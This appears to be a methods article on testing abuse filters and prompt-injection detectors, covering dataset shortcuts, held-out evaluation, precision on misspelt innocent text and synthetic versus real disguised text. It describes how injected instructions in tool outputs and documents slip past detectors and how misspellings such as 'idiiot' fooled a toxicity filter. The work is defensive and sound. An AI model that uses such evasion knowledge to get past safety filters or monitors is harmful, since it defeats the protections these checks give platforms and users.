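| Harmful and innocent | Source and period | The classifier recognises the source |
| Perturbed harmful and perturbed innocent | Kinds and amount of perturbation | A filter that flags all odd spelling looks accurate |

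In synthetic tests, attacked and clean text match automatically, but with authentic samples the match depends on the annotator, who may change more than the disguise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) deals with a similar problem in tests that send encoded harmful requests to language models. The encoded request comes inside a template with a notice that the text is encoded and an instruction to work with it, so comparing it with the plain request measures the combined effect of the template and the encoding. The paper separates the two effects by adding a version with the template around unencoded text.

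Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, produced exact pairs of attacked and clean outputs for prompt injections by running the same sequence of tool calls twice, once with an instruction planted in the data and once without. An output counted as attacked only if it differed from the matching output from the clean run. Searching for the planted text would have missed some cases, because the software changes the line breaks when it formats an output.

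Harmful and innocent text should at least come from the same platform, language and months. The topics should match too, because a filter could otherwise separate threats from recipes by topic alone. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) often pairs a phishing email with a legitimate one set in the same workplace scenario. Adding typical warning signs made the phishing emails easier to detect, but also made the legitimate ones more likely to be misclassified. All the emails are synthetic, so the dataset is more useful as an example of how to pair messages than as a source of realistic ones.

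Innocent messages that closely match harmful ones are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so it helps to have two sets of innocent text. A random sample from the platform gives the false positive rate to expect in deployment. A closely matched set shows whether the filter reacts to harm or just to the subject.

The people testing a filter shouldn't write all the matched messages themselves. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts about security, some from public collections and some that they had written to their own guidelines. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test but flagged about a third of the public prompts. Training on extra harmless examples almost eliminated the false alarms on their own prompts, and testing on those alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but many false alarms remained on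 the public prompts.

Tests leave out perturbed innocent text more often than any other part. If a team runs VIPER only on the harmful messages, a rule that flags every accented letter will catch nearly all of them and raise no false alarms on plain English, but it would also flag "café". The disguised texts in *PIDS-Bench* can't reveal this flaw because all 405 are attacks.

A quick remedy is to run the generator on the innocent messages too, which gives both groups the same perturbations. But the evaluator also needs innocent messages with their writers' own misspellings, which the cleaning step in NoisyHate removed.

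### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows how much a score can depend on familiar sources. The study covers malicious prompts to AI systems, including prompt injections and requests for harmful content, and not disguised abuse, but the problem is the same. It combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. (One very small dataset is merged into another for most of the results, which leaves six mixed ones.)

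Because of this composition, recognising which dataset a prompt came from is very useful for predicting its label. By the published dataset sizes, 61% of the prompts come from datasets with only one label. A program that only identified the dataset and answered with its more common label would be right about 90% of the time, without any information about what an attack is.

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from, using a language model's internal activity. It was right 96.6% of the time on a processed version of the activity and 89.1% on the raw version, which the main attack classifier used. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

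In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the texts, divides them into (say) five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test. Each part contains texts from every large dataset, so the classifier has always trained on the sources it meets in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing changes how the texts are divided:

1. Set one dataset aside, with all its texts.
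2. Train the classifier from scratch on the other datasets.
3. Use it to score every text in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Put that dataset back, set aside the next one and start again, until each has had a turn.
5. Report the results for each dataset as well as for all of them together.

Fomin compares the two methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent text. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. With activity from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the tested dataset was held out. The share of pairs ranked the wrong way round therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

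Six of the datasets came with an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business email) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
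| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. Every Enron email is innocent, so the false positive rate for Enron is 0.8% in the ordinary test and 17.4% when Enron is held out. A company relying on the ordinary test would expect the classifier to block about one business email in 125. If the company's email were as unfamiliar to the classifier as the held-out Enron email, the classifier would block about one in six.

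The gap also appears in datasets with mixed labels. It averaged 12.5 points across the five that remain after excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from shortcuts. Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Holding out a dataset can also remove a whole type of attack from training. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts, so the classifier may have done worse on Mosscap because those attacks were new to it. The pooled AUC also combines scores from a different classifier for each held-out dataset. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the combined ranking gets worse even if each ranks its own texts well.

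Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, so the paper's comparison of its classifier with competing products deserves some caution. Bias is less of a concern for the main result, because it makes the paper's own classifier look worse.

A classifier's performance on a held-out dataset can differ from its performance in deployment. Researchers chose and published the dataset, perhaps using the same methods as for the others, and if so, performance could drop more in real use than it does in the test. If the datasets are unlike anything the classifier will encounter, the test could overstate or understate the drop. Holding out a dataset also doesn't test how well the classifier handles people who are trying to evade it.

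### Testing a detector that someone else trained

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the defence, which a buyer of a finished product usually can't do. The buyer can instead find out what the developers trained it on and test it on the kind of text it will process.

Liu did both for publicly available prompt-injection detectors. With the threshold (the score above which a detector flags a text) set to flag 1% of innocent texts, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which contains the output of tools that AI agents use. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Across all the detectors, rankings on the two benchmarks were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

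Innocent text from the wrong source was just as misleading. ProtectAI v2, another detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails at its default threshold. But it flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in a second agent benchmark. These outputs are short records and confirmations. PIGuard gave the maximum attack score of 1.00 to one that only confirmed a password change.

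*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) sets the thresholds of three released detectors so that each flags 1% of the innocent prompts in one dataset, then applies the same thresholds to other datasets. The miss rate on those other datasets ranged from 1% for one detector on jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) to 97% on instructions hidden in documents. On the original dataset, the detectors missed between 53% and 84% of attacks.

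When the detectors missed attacks, they rated them harmless with an average confidence of 99% or more. This is largely because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028. The detectors would have caught an attack that scored 0.03, so every missed attack had to score very low. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks averaged about 0.001 to 0.007, mostly well below the threshold. Sending only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not have caught these attacks.

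The false positive rate also rose above 1%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the innocent documents and 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. Resetting its threshold to flag 1% of the innocent documents made it miss over 98% of the attacks hidden in them. Its AUC on those documents was below 0.5, so it tended to score the innocent ones higher than the attacked ones.

A language model used as the detector failed for a different reason. It had an AUC of 0.909 on instructions meant to change the form of a model's answer, such as its language, but it missed 80.5% of them at the fixed threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the innocent documents, so the threshold could have been lowered to catch more of the instructions. An evaluator who reports AUC should therefore also report recall and the false positive rate at the threshold the filter will use.

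Biswas had first trained a detector for this study, but it flagged nearly every innocent document from an unfamiliar source. The paper attributes this to the detector "detecting domain, not injection", the same problem as with the film reviews.

### What misspelt innocent text does to precision

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. It determines how much of a moderator's time goes on false alarms, and it depends heavily on the innocent text in the test.

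In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them attacks, and a filter has a recall of 0.80. The evaluator measured false positives only on well-spelt innocent text, where the rate was 1%. But the filter flags 10% of the 1,000 innocent posts that contain misspellings or playful spellings.

| | Predicted by the test | On the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 80 | 80 |
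| Well-spelt innocent posts flagged | 99 of 9,900 | 89 of 8,900 |
| Misspelt innocent posts flagged | none in the test | 100 of 1,000 |
| All posts flagged | 179 | 269 |
| **Precision** | **44.7%** | **29.7%** |

The misspelt posts make up about a tenth of the innocent posts but cause more than half of the false alarms. Recall is the same in both columns, so adding more attacks to the test would not have revealed the difference.

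In general, let π be the share of posts that are attacks, r the recall, m the share of innocent posts that are misspelt, and f and g the false positive rates on well-spelt and misspelt innocent posts:

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)((1 − m)f + mg))

An evaluator can estimate m from a random sample of the platform's posts and g from a few hundred misspelt innocent posts. If g is measured at 10% on 300 such posts, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, which puts precision in the example between about 26% and 34%.

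The share of attacks matters even more. If half the posts in the test were attacks, the same filter would have a precision of 98.8% on well-spelt text. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark of phishing websites, points out that several earlier phishing benchmarks used this half-and-half split.

A rate of one attack in 100 texts is realistic for some kinds of abuse. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets. Part of that drop occurs because average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, even if the detector recognises them equally well. But detectors also had trouble with the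 innocent text, as nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

A small innocent set can also fail to reveal a serious false positive problem. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on deliberately difficult harmless messages, some of them made by minimally editing harmful ones. The service flagged none in three of six categories. But each category had only 115 to 118 harmless English messages, so the true false positive rate in those three could have been as high as 3.2%. At that rate, if one message in 100 were harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct.

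### Checking a test set for shortcuts

Before running a defence, the evaluator should test whether a classifier can predict each text's source. The test should compare texts with the same label, such as innocent emails from the phishing victims' inboxes and innocent emails from the other collection. Otherwise the classifier may succeed by recognising attacks, which the defence is supposed to detect. If a simple word-counting model can easily separate the two innocent groups, the sources don't match, and the evaluator should replace one of them or at least report false positives for each separately.

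*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, includes a similar-sounding check in which a model tries to tell training texts from test texts. When the split is random, both halves contain the same mixture, so the model should fail however badly the attacks and the innocent texts are matched. Its failure therefore provides little evidence about shortcuts.

The next step is to hold out whole sources. Each should ideally contain both harmful and innocent text, since a source with only one label can't show whether the filter separates the two. The evaluator has to set the threshold on the other sources and keep it fixed, as in the study by Biswas. Adjusting it to each held-out source will give a better result than a deployed filter could achieve.

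Splitting the data by author stops a classifier from scoring well by recognising someone's style. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in one well-known Twitter dataset, and their tweets were in both the training and the test data. Words like "football" were also among the strongest signs of hate speech in that dataset. Where authors are unknown, as with bulk fraud, the data can be split by campaign instead.

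The test messages should also be later than the training messages, as in *PhreshPhish*, because a deployed filter only receives new messages. The innocent messages need the same cut-off date as the attacks. If only the attacks are recent, a filter could tell the two apart by mentions of recent news.

All versions of a message, clean and perturbed, belong on the same side of the split. Ordinary duplicate searches can miss the perturbed copies. Goehausen and Sousa treat two texts as near-duplicates if they share at least 80% of their five-character sequences, counting each different sequence once. Changing one letter alters up to five of those sequences, so three scattered changes in a 100-character message can lower the overlap to about 73%. Searching the clean versions instead avoids this problem.

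The last check is to compare length and formatting. Goehausen and Sousa flag a correlation above 0.3 between a text's length and its score, and calculate it for each source as well as overall, since opposite biases can cancel out. A cruder test is to train a model only on length, the number of line breaks, the share of capitals and the presence of links. If it predicts the label well, a defence could be relying on the same features.

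Some of these differences come from preparing the data. Placeholders that replace personal details are easy to overlook. If the attacks contain "[NAME]" and the innocent messages contain real names, a classifier can learn to treat the placeholder as a sign of fraud. The evaluator should run the same cleaning script on every message.

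## Scoring a defence on both kinds of text and reading the difference

An evaluator who has real attacks and their restored clean versions can also run a generator on the clean versions. Each harmful message then exists in clean, synthetic and authentic forms. If a defence catches one form and misses another, the disguise is the cause, since the message is the same in all three.

The procedure has five steps:

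1. Fix the defence before scoring any attacks. This covers the model version, the prompt (for a language model) and the threshold, which the evaluator sets on separate innocent text from the platform.
2. Score all three forms of every harmful message, and score the innocent messages with their writers' own misspellings left in.
3. Calculate recall for each type of perturbation, with a margin of error.
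4. Reweight the synthetic and authentic scores to the real perturbation mix.
5. Do the same for at least one other defence, and check whether the synthetic and authentic text rank the defences in the same order.

A language model that answers only "offensive" or "not offensive" has no threshold to set, but rewording its prompt can raise recall and false alarms together, much as lowering a threshold would. The evaluator should therefore report both for every prompt.

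In an invented example, an evaluator has 300 real attacks, 100 of each of three types, and a generator has disguised the clean versions of the same messages.

| Type | Share of real attacks | A, synthetic | A, authentic | B, synthetic | B, authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered letters | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Sound-alikes | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Several at once | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
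| **Reweighted recall** | | 0.875 | 0.692 | 0.805 | 0.768 |

Defence A leads by 7 points on synthetic text, but B leads by 7.6 points on authentic text. All four totals use the same mix of attack types, so the mix can't explain why A scores 18 points lower on authentic text. The generated attacks must be easier for A than real attacks of the same type, and this difference is the second part of the error formula. Sound-alikes account for 14 of the 18 points (0.60 × 0.23), so the evaluator should start by reading the real sound-alikes that A missed.

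With nₖ attacks of type k in the sample, the 95% margin of error on reweighted recall is

1.96 × √(Σ pₖ² rₖ(1 − rₖ) ÷ nₖ)

This gives a margin of about 6 points either side for each defence on authentic text. Sound-alikes contribute almost nine-tenths of A's variance (the sum under the root), so collecting more of them would narrow A's margin fastest. The ranges for A (0.63 to 0.75) and B (0.71 to 0.82) overlap, but a paired test could still show a difference because both defences classified the same messages.

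### Chinese text disguised by sound

Many Chinese characters sound the same or nearly the same, so a writer can replace an offensive character with a harmless one and rely on readers to recognise the sound. Pinyin, the standard romanisation, records that sound, so giving a model the pinyin along with the text is an obvious defence. Two studies tested this defence, one on generated replacements and one on real comments, and reached opposite conclusions.

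For the synthetic test, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, took 4,582 sentences from an existing dataset, half of them offensive. A program replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence with homophones from a dictionary. Four language models then judged whether each sentence was offensive. The researchers had trained three of the models, all fairly small, on another set of offensive Chinese text. They only prompted the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

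The scores are macro F1. The formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for offensive sentences and the F1 for inoffensive ones. These are the results with Chinese prompts:

| Model | Clean text | Homophones | Homophones with pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.651 |
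| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.741 |

In Xiao and colleagues' results, pinyin raised GPT-4o's score on the disguised sentences by 1.4 points with the Chinese prompt and 1.0 with an English one, although they write that it reduced the performance of all the models on those sentences. On clean text, pinyin lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.3 points with the Chinese prompt.

GPT-4o's gain from pinyin may be noise. A homophone normally has the same pinyin as the character it replaces, so a prompt that contains only pinyin should be identical for the clean and disguised versions of a sentence. The three smaller models did get identical scores on the two versions. GPT-4o's scores differed by 1.8 points with one prompt and 2.9 with the other. If its inputs were identical too, these differences are variation between runs, and they are larger than the gain.

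Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, objected that dictionary rules produce simple, predictable replacements. Real users mostly choose near-homophones, which differ from the original in tone or in a similar consonant, such as "z" for "zh". The researchers collected 500 comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, for a dataset called PCR-ToxiCN. Half are offensive. They sorted the comments into four types by what replaces the original character:

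| Type | Replacement | Offensive | Innocent | F1 of Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanzi | Another Chinese character | 169 | 183 | 0.574 |
| Alphabet | Latin letters, such as pinyin or initials | 50 | 37 | 0.891 |
| Numerical | A digit that sounds similar | 13 | 19 | 0.741 |
| Mixed | At least two of these | 18 | 11 | 0.875 |

One Hanzi example calls someone "boiling stuff", which sounds like the Chinese for "worthless trash". In an innocent numerical example, "88" stands for "bye-bye" because of how the digits sound. All the innocent comments contain replacements, usually jokes or typing errors, so a model can't do well just by flagging odd characters.

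Guo and colleagues paraphrased the longer comments to avoid copyright problems, so not every comment is strictly authentic. They also removed comments that were unclear without context, which probably made the test easier. They chose equal numbers of offensive and innocent comments, so the set can't be used to estimate how common either is on RedNote.

The best F1 was 0.672, from OpenAI's o3-mini. F1 is a poor guide here because it ignores innocent comments that a model correctly leaves unflagged. On a half-offensive test, a useless filter that flagged every comment would have an F1 of 0.667, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. By comparison, o3-mini classified 73.4% of the comments correctly and flagged only 19 of the 250 innocent ones.

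Pinyin helped both models Guo and colleagues tried it on. The last column, calculated from their published counts, puts the results on the same scale as the synthetic test.

| Model | Offensive flagged (of 250) | Innocent flagged (of 250) | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 | 0.597 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o with pinyin | 125 | 9 | 0.651 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 | 37 | 0.627 | 0.679 |
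| Qwen2.5-32B with pinyin | 145 | 39 | 0.668 | 0.707 |

GPT-4o gained 3.4 points of macro F1 on real comments and 1.4 on generated replacements. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, but someone who read only the synthetic study's conclusion might have rejected a useful defence.

The difference is hard to attribute to synthetic text because so much else changed. The posts were different, Guo and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4o, and their other model was much larger than the three that did worse with pinyin in 2024. They also warned the model in the standard prompt that a comment might contain homophones, but left this warning out of the pinyin prompt. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of adding pinyin and removing the warning, and pinyin alone may have helped more than the figures suggest.

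There is also a reason to expect the opposite result. Exact homophones leave the pinyin unchanged, while real near-homophones often change it, so the generated replacements should have suited this defence better. Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out tone marks, but a swapped consonant still changes the pinyin. Running one model version on both datasets with the same prompts would take few resources and would answer the question much better than comparing the two papers.

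Guo and colleagues also did not score the models on versions of the comments restored to ordinary spelling. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive ones without pinyin, but it might have missed some of those in ordinary spelling too.

### Counting the messages that changed

With pinyin, GPT-4o's recall on the real comments rose from 43.6% to 50.0%, a gain of 16 comments. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two figures came from separate samples of 250 comments, the margin on their difference would be 8.7 points, more than the 6.4-point gain.

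But GPT-4o classified the same 250 comments both times. The comments it caught both times, or missed both times, don't affect the gain. Let b be the number it caught only with pinyin, c the number it caught only without pinyin, and n the total:

gain = (b − c) ÷ n

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The published totals show that b − c is 16, but b and c could have many values. Three possibilities are:

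| Caught only with pinyin | Caught only without | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 6.4 points | 3.4 to 9.4 |
| 26 | 10 | 6.4 points | 1.8 to 11.0 |
| 46 | 30 | 6.4 points | −0.4 to 13.2 |

Pinyin clearly helped in the top row. In the bottom row, it changed many decisions in both directions, so the gain could be luck. McNemar's test makes this comparison by treating each changed comment as a coin toss. If pinyin made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 30 would occur about one time in twelve, and a split of 16 to 0 would almost never occur.

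A paper can report b and c in one extra line, though publishing the decision on every message is better. The same method can compare two defences on authentic text, or one defence on the synthetic and authentic versions of each message. If the evaluator oversampled rare types, they should calculate the gain and its margin within each type, then combine the results using the types' real proportions.

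The results for twenty near-identical copies of one fraudulent email will usually change together, so counting them separately makes the margin of error too narrow. A cluster bootstrap avoids this by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related messages, such as campaigns, and recalculating the gain each time.

A paired test that finds no clear difference doesn't prove that the synthetic and authentic tests agree, since a small sample can hide a large gap. To show agreement, the evaluator has to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand and check that the whole interval lies within it. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) does this for privacy software, comparing how well detectors find personal details in documents before and after a program replaces those details with invented ones. Recall fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.65 points for the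 drop. The drop is real, but the whole interval is within a two-point limit. The overall result did not hold for every benchmark and detector, which is another reason to report the types separately.

For a content filter, a gap of five points between the two scores might be acceptable. If a fifth of the messages change result between the two kinds of text, half in each direction, the margin of error on the gap is about 5.5 points with 250 messages and 2.8 with 1,000. So 250 messages would be too few to show agreement within five points, even if the two scores were identical.

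### Newer models on real coded text

The models in both pinyin studies are now old. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, tested somewhat newer ones on Chinese Google Maps reviews, whose writers sometimes disguise complaints. In the title's example, the Chinese for "newspaper eat" sounds like the Chinese for "not tasty" said quickly.

GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.74 for spotting coded language, Gemini-2.5-Flash 0.77 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.78, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had 0.56. Only 900 of the 7,744 reviews in the dataset contain coded language, so flagging every review would give an F1 of about 0.21. A score of 0.78 is therefore a far better result here than it would be on the RedNote set, where half the texts are offensive. However, the task was to spot coded language whether or not it was abusive, and many of the codes are harmless, including the most common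 one, a cute spelling of the Chinese word for "of".

The study also compares coded reviews with their decoded versions, which separates the effect of the code from the difficulty of the review. Models predicted each reviewer's star rating, and the researchers measured the average squared error. GPT-5-mini's error was 0.68 on coded reviews, 0.55 on the same reviews after decoding and 0.52 on ordinary reviews, so most of its extra error came from the code. DeepSeek-V3.2's error was 0.80 on coded reviews and 0.82 after decoding, so decoding didn't help it. Without the decoded versions, an evaluator would have blamed the code in both cases.

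### Misspellings in machine translation

Machine translation researchers had disagreed about synthetic errors years earlier. Their experiments concern accidental misspellings and now-obsolete models, but they show why training on synthetic text sometimes helps with human errors and sometimes doesn't.

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) trained models on text with scrambled letters or keyboard typos, then tested them on misspellings people had made. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) tried a different set of synthetic errors. The table gives German-to-English results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

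| Study | Errors in the training text | Clean test | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk | None | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| | Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 13.9 |
| | Scrambled words | 33.7 | 14.5 |
| | Both of these | 32.0 | 15.6 |
| | Human misspellings | 25.8 | 34.6 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | None | 34.2 | 12.5 |
| | Deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters | 33.5 | 23.3 |
| | The same without deletions | not given | 15.0 |

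Synthetic training barely helped with human misspellings in the earlier study, but in the later one it recovered half of the BLEU lost to them.

The main difference seems to be which errors the programs generated. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German misspellings and found that 34% came from how words sound and 32% were missing letters, neither of which their rules produced directly. Karpukhin and colleagues added deletions and insertions, and most of the benefit disappeared when they removed the deletions. Random deletion prepared the model for words whose letters were no longer in their usual positions, even though it doesn't closely resemble human error.

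The amount of noise differed too. Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of the training words unchanged and made new errors on each pass through the text, whereas Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word they could and kept one fixed set of errors. The models' designs also differed. The test without deletions is good evidence that the type of error mattered, but neither study isolated the effects of the other differences.

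Both test sets were hybrids of real misspellings and correct sentences. In the hardest German test of the 2019 study, about 39% of the words were misspelt. With 2.4% misspelt, synthetic training gained only 0.2 BLEU. The results on real misspellings had suggested that the method would help on social media, but Karpukhin and colleagues found no meaningful gain when they tested whole Reddit posts with nothing inserted. French to English rose from 23.6 to 24.1, and English to French fell from 21.1 to 20.6. They attribute this to slang, new words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique".

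### Language models and real typing errors

The recent MulTypo study, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, makes a similar comparison without any training. It tests language models on its own keyboard-based typos, random typos, and real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives the scores of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, on school maths problems.

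| Share of words altered | Random typos | Real errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

At 10%, MulTypo's typos gave almost the same score as the real errors, while the random ones made the model look 6 points too weak. At 70%, the random typos were off by 4 points, and MulTypo's made the model look 22 points too strong. Human judges had mostly rated MulTypo's output as more natural, so typos that look natural can still give the wrong score. In 12 of the study's 15 comparisons across five tasks, MulTypo's typos did less damage than both alternatives.

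One possible reason is that MulTypo never alters numbers, which matter a great deal in a maths problem. A collection of real errors may also be a flawed test if it picks up other kinds of changes. The Wikipedia collection, for example, includes some edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning.

The lowest rate is the most relevant for careless typing. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a finding that roughly a quarter of words in real text messages depart from standard spelling, and many of those will be deliberate abbreviations. Someone disguising a message may alter far more, as the bitcoin extortion emails showed, so an evaluator should measure the rate on the platform before choosing a rate to test.

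The Wikipedia errors come from Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. They tested nine language models in six languages and reported average losses of 2.3 to 4.3 points. Those averages combine three tasks, one of which used generated typos because the real list contained few names of people and places. Losses were 4.4 to 6.5 points on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which used real misspellings. The collection includes only misspellings one character away from the correct word.

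Generated errors remain common even in languages that have collections of real ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) wrote rules to generate five kinds of error. They did not use the existing Japanese collections because those were built to test spelling correction. But they could have inserted the real misspellings into their test questions, as Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues did.

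Their results still illustrate why recall by type matters. Swapped or wrong keystrokes consistently lowered the accuracy of eleven models, while choosing the wrong homophone had a limited effect. People type Japanese in Latin letters, which software converts into characters, so one wrong key can garble a whole word. An average over the five kinds would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers chose to include.

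### The case for synthetic tests

An evaluator can learn from real attacks that a defence fails without learning why. With a generator, the evaluator can alter 10% of the characters in a message, then 20%, then 30%, and find the point at which recall collapses. Real messages rarely come in such a series. The evaluator also knows the original clean text of a synthetic message, whereas the clean text of a real one has to be restored and is never quite certain.

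Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used these advantages in *RiskChainBench*. They wrote 600 Chinese messages that direct people to a website, then had a program disguise each one in six ways, making 3,600. The program logs every edit so that another program can reverse it exactly. All the web addresses use an ending reserved for testing, so nobody who downloads the data can follow a link to a live scam. Ten models had to work out the address, and their success rates ranged from 35.2% to 95.2%. The test clearly separates strong models from weak ones, and the best result suggests that a current model can read quite heavy disguise. The test doesn't show how often the models would succeed on messages from a real platform, because the researchers used none.

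Scale matters most for rare attacks. PCR-ToxiCN has only 13 offensive comments with numerical replacements. If a model caught 10 of them, its true recall on that type could be anywhere from about 50% to 92%. Finding more real examples is slow. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews to find 19 with coded language. A generator could produce a thousand numerical replacements in a minute, and the evaluator could check a sample for meaning.

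Real samples also contain only what attackers have already tried. When a platform adds a feature, or an evaluator thinks of a disguise that nobody seems to have tried, only generated text can test the defence before attackers use either. Wan and colleagues found 184 distinct coded expressions, of which more than half (111) occurred only once, so even a defence that handles every known example will still face many new ones.

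Some attackers also use generators, as the regular patterns in the bitcoin emails suggest. If an evaluator can identify the generator a group used, text from that generator is probably the best available test of how the defence will handle the group's next campaign.

These are strong reasons to keep a synthetic test, particularly for finding faults and checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but its score is not an estimate of recall in deployment. The score will sometimes still lead to the right decision, as it did for the choice of normaliser in the BitAbuse experiment, but an evaluator can only know this after also testing on some real attacks.

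### What each combination of scores means

In this table, "high" means recall reaches the level the platform needs. All scores should use the same threshold and perturbation mix.

| Clean | Synthetic | Authentic | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The defence handles these attacks, or has trained on near-copies of them | Search the training data for copies, then test on newer attacks |
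| High | High | Low | The generator leaves out real disguises or makes them too easy | Read the authentic misses, add what is missing to the generator and don't rely on the synthetic score |
| High | Low | High | The generated attacks are unusually hard or no longer harmful, or the real sample contains mostly easy attacks | Have people label the synthetic misses, and check how the real attacks were collected |
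| High | Low | Low | Disguise defeats the defence | Compare the misses by type and improve the defence where the real mix is heaviest |
| Low | Low | Low | The classifier misses the harm even in standard spelling, or the threshold is too high | Fix the classifier or threshold before working on disguises |
| Low | High | High | The defence reacts to odd spelling, not to harm | Measure false positives on misspelt innocent text |
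| Low | High | Low | The defence recognises the generator's habits | Test with a different generator and retrain on more varied text |
| Low | Low | High | The real attacks carry some other clue, such as a familiar link or template | Look for shortcuts and hold out whole campaigns |

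## Testing against attackers who reword after being blocked

In 2017, anyone could type a comment into the demonstration page of Google's Perspective and see how toxic the service rated it. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, found that a comment ending "you're an idiot" scored 0.84, while the same comment with "idiiot" scored 0.20. By 2022, when Ye and colleagues rescored the altered comment for *NoisyHate*, it got 0.88. They also rescored three other published attacks:

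| Altered word | Clean comment, original test | Altered comment, original test | Altered comment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiiot" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| "mo.ron" | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| "bullshkt" | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| "corbyn" in look-alike letters | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

All four examples now scored above 0.5, so a team that still used them as its test would have measured 100% recall. Yet Perspective was 14 points less accurate on the human spellings in *NoisyHate* than on the clean sentences. The four examples had been public for years, and the model may have learned those spellings without getting much better at others. Ye and colleagues give no 2022 scores for the clean comments, so it is unclear how much of each original gap remained.

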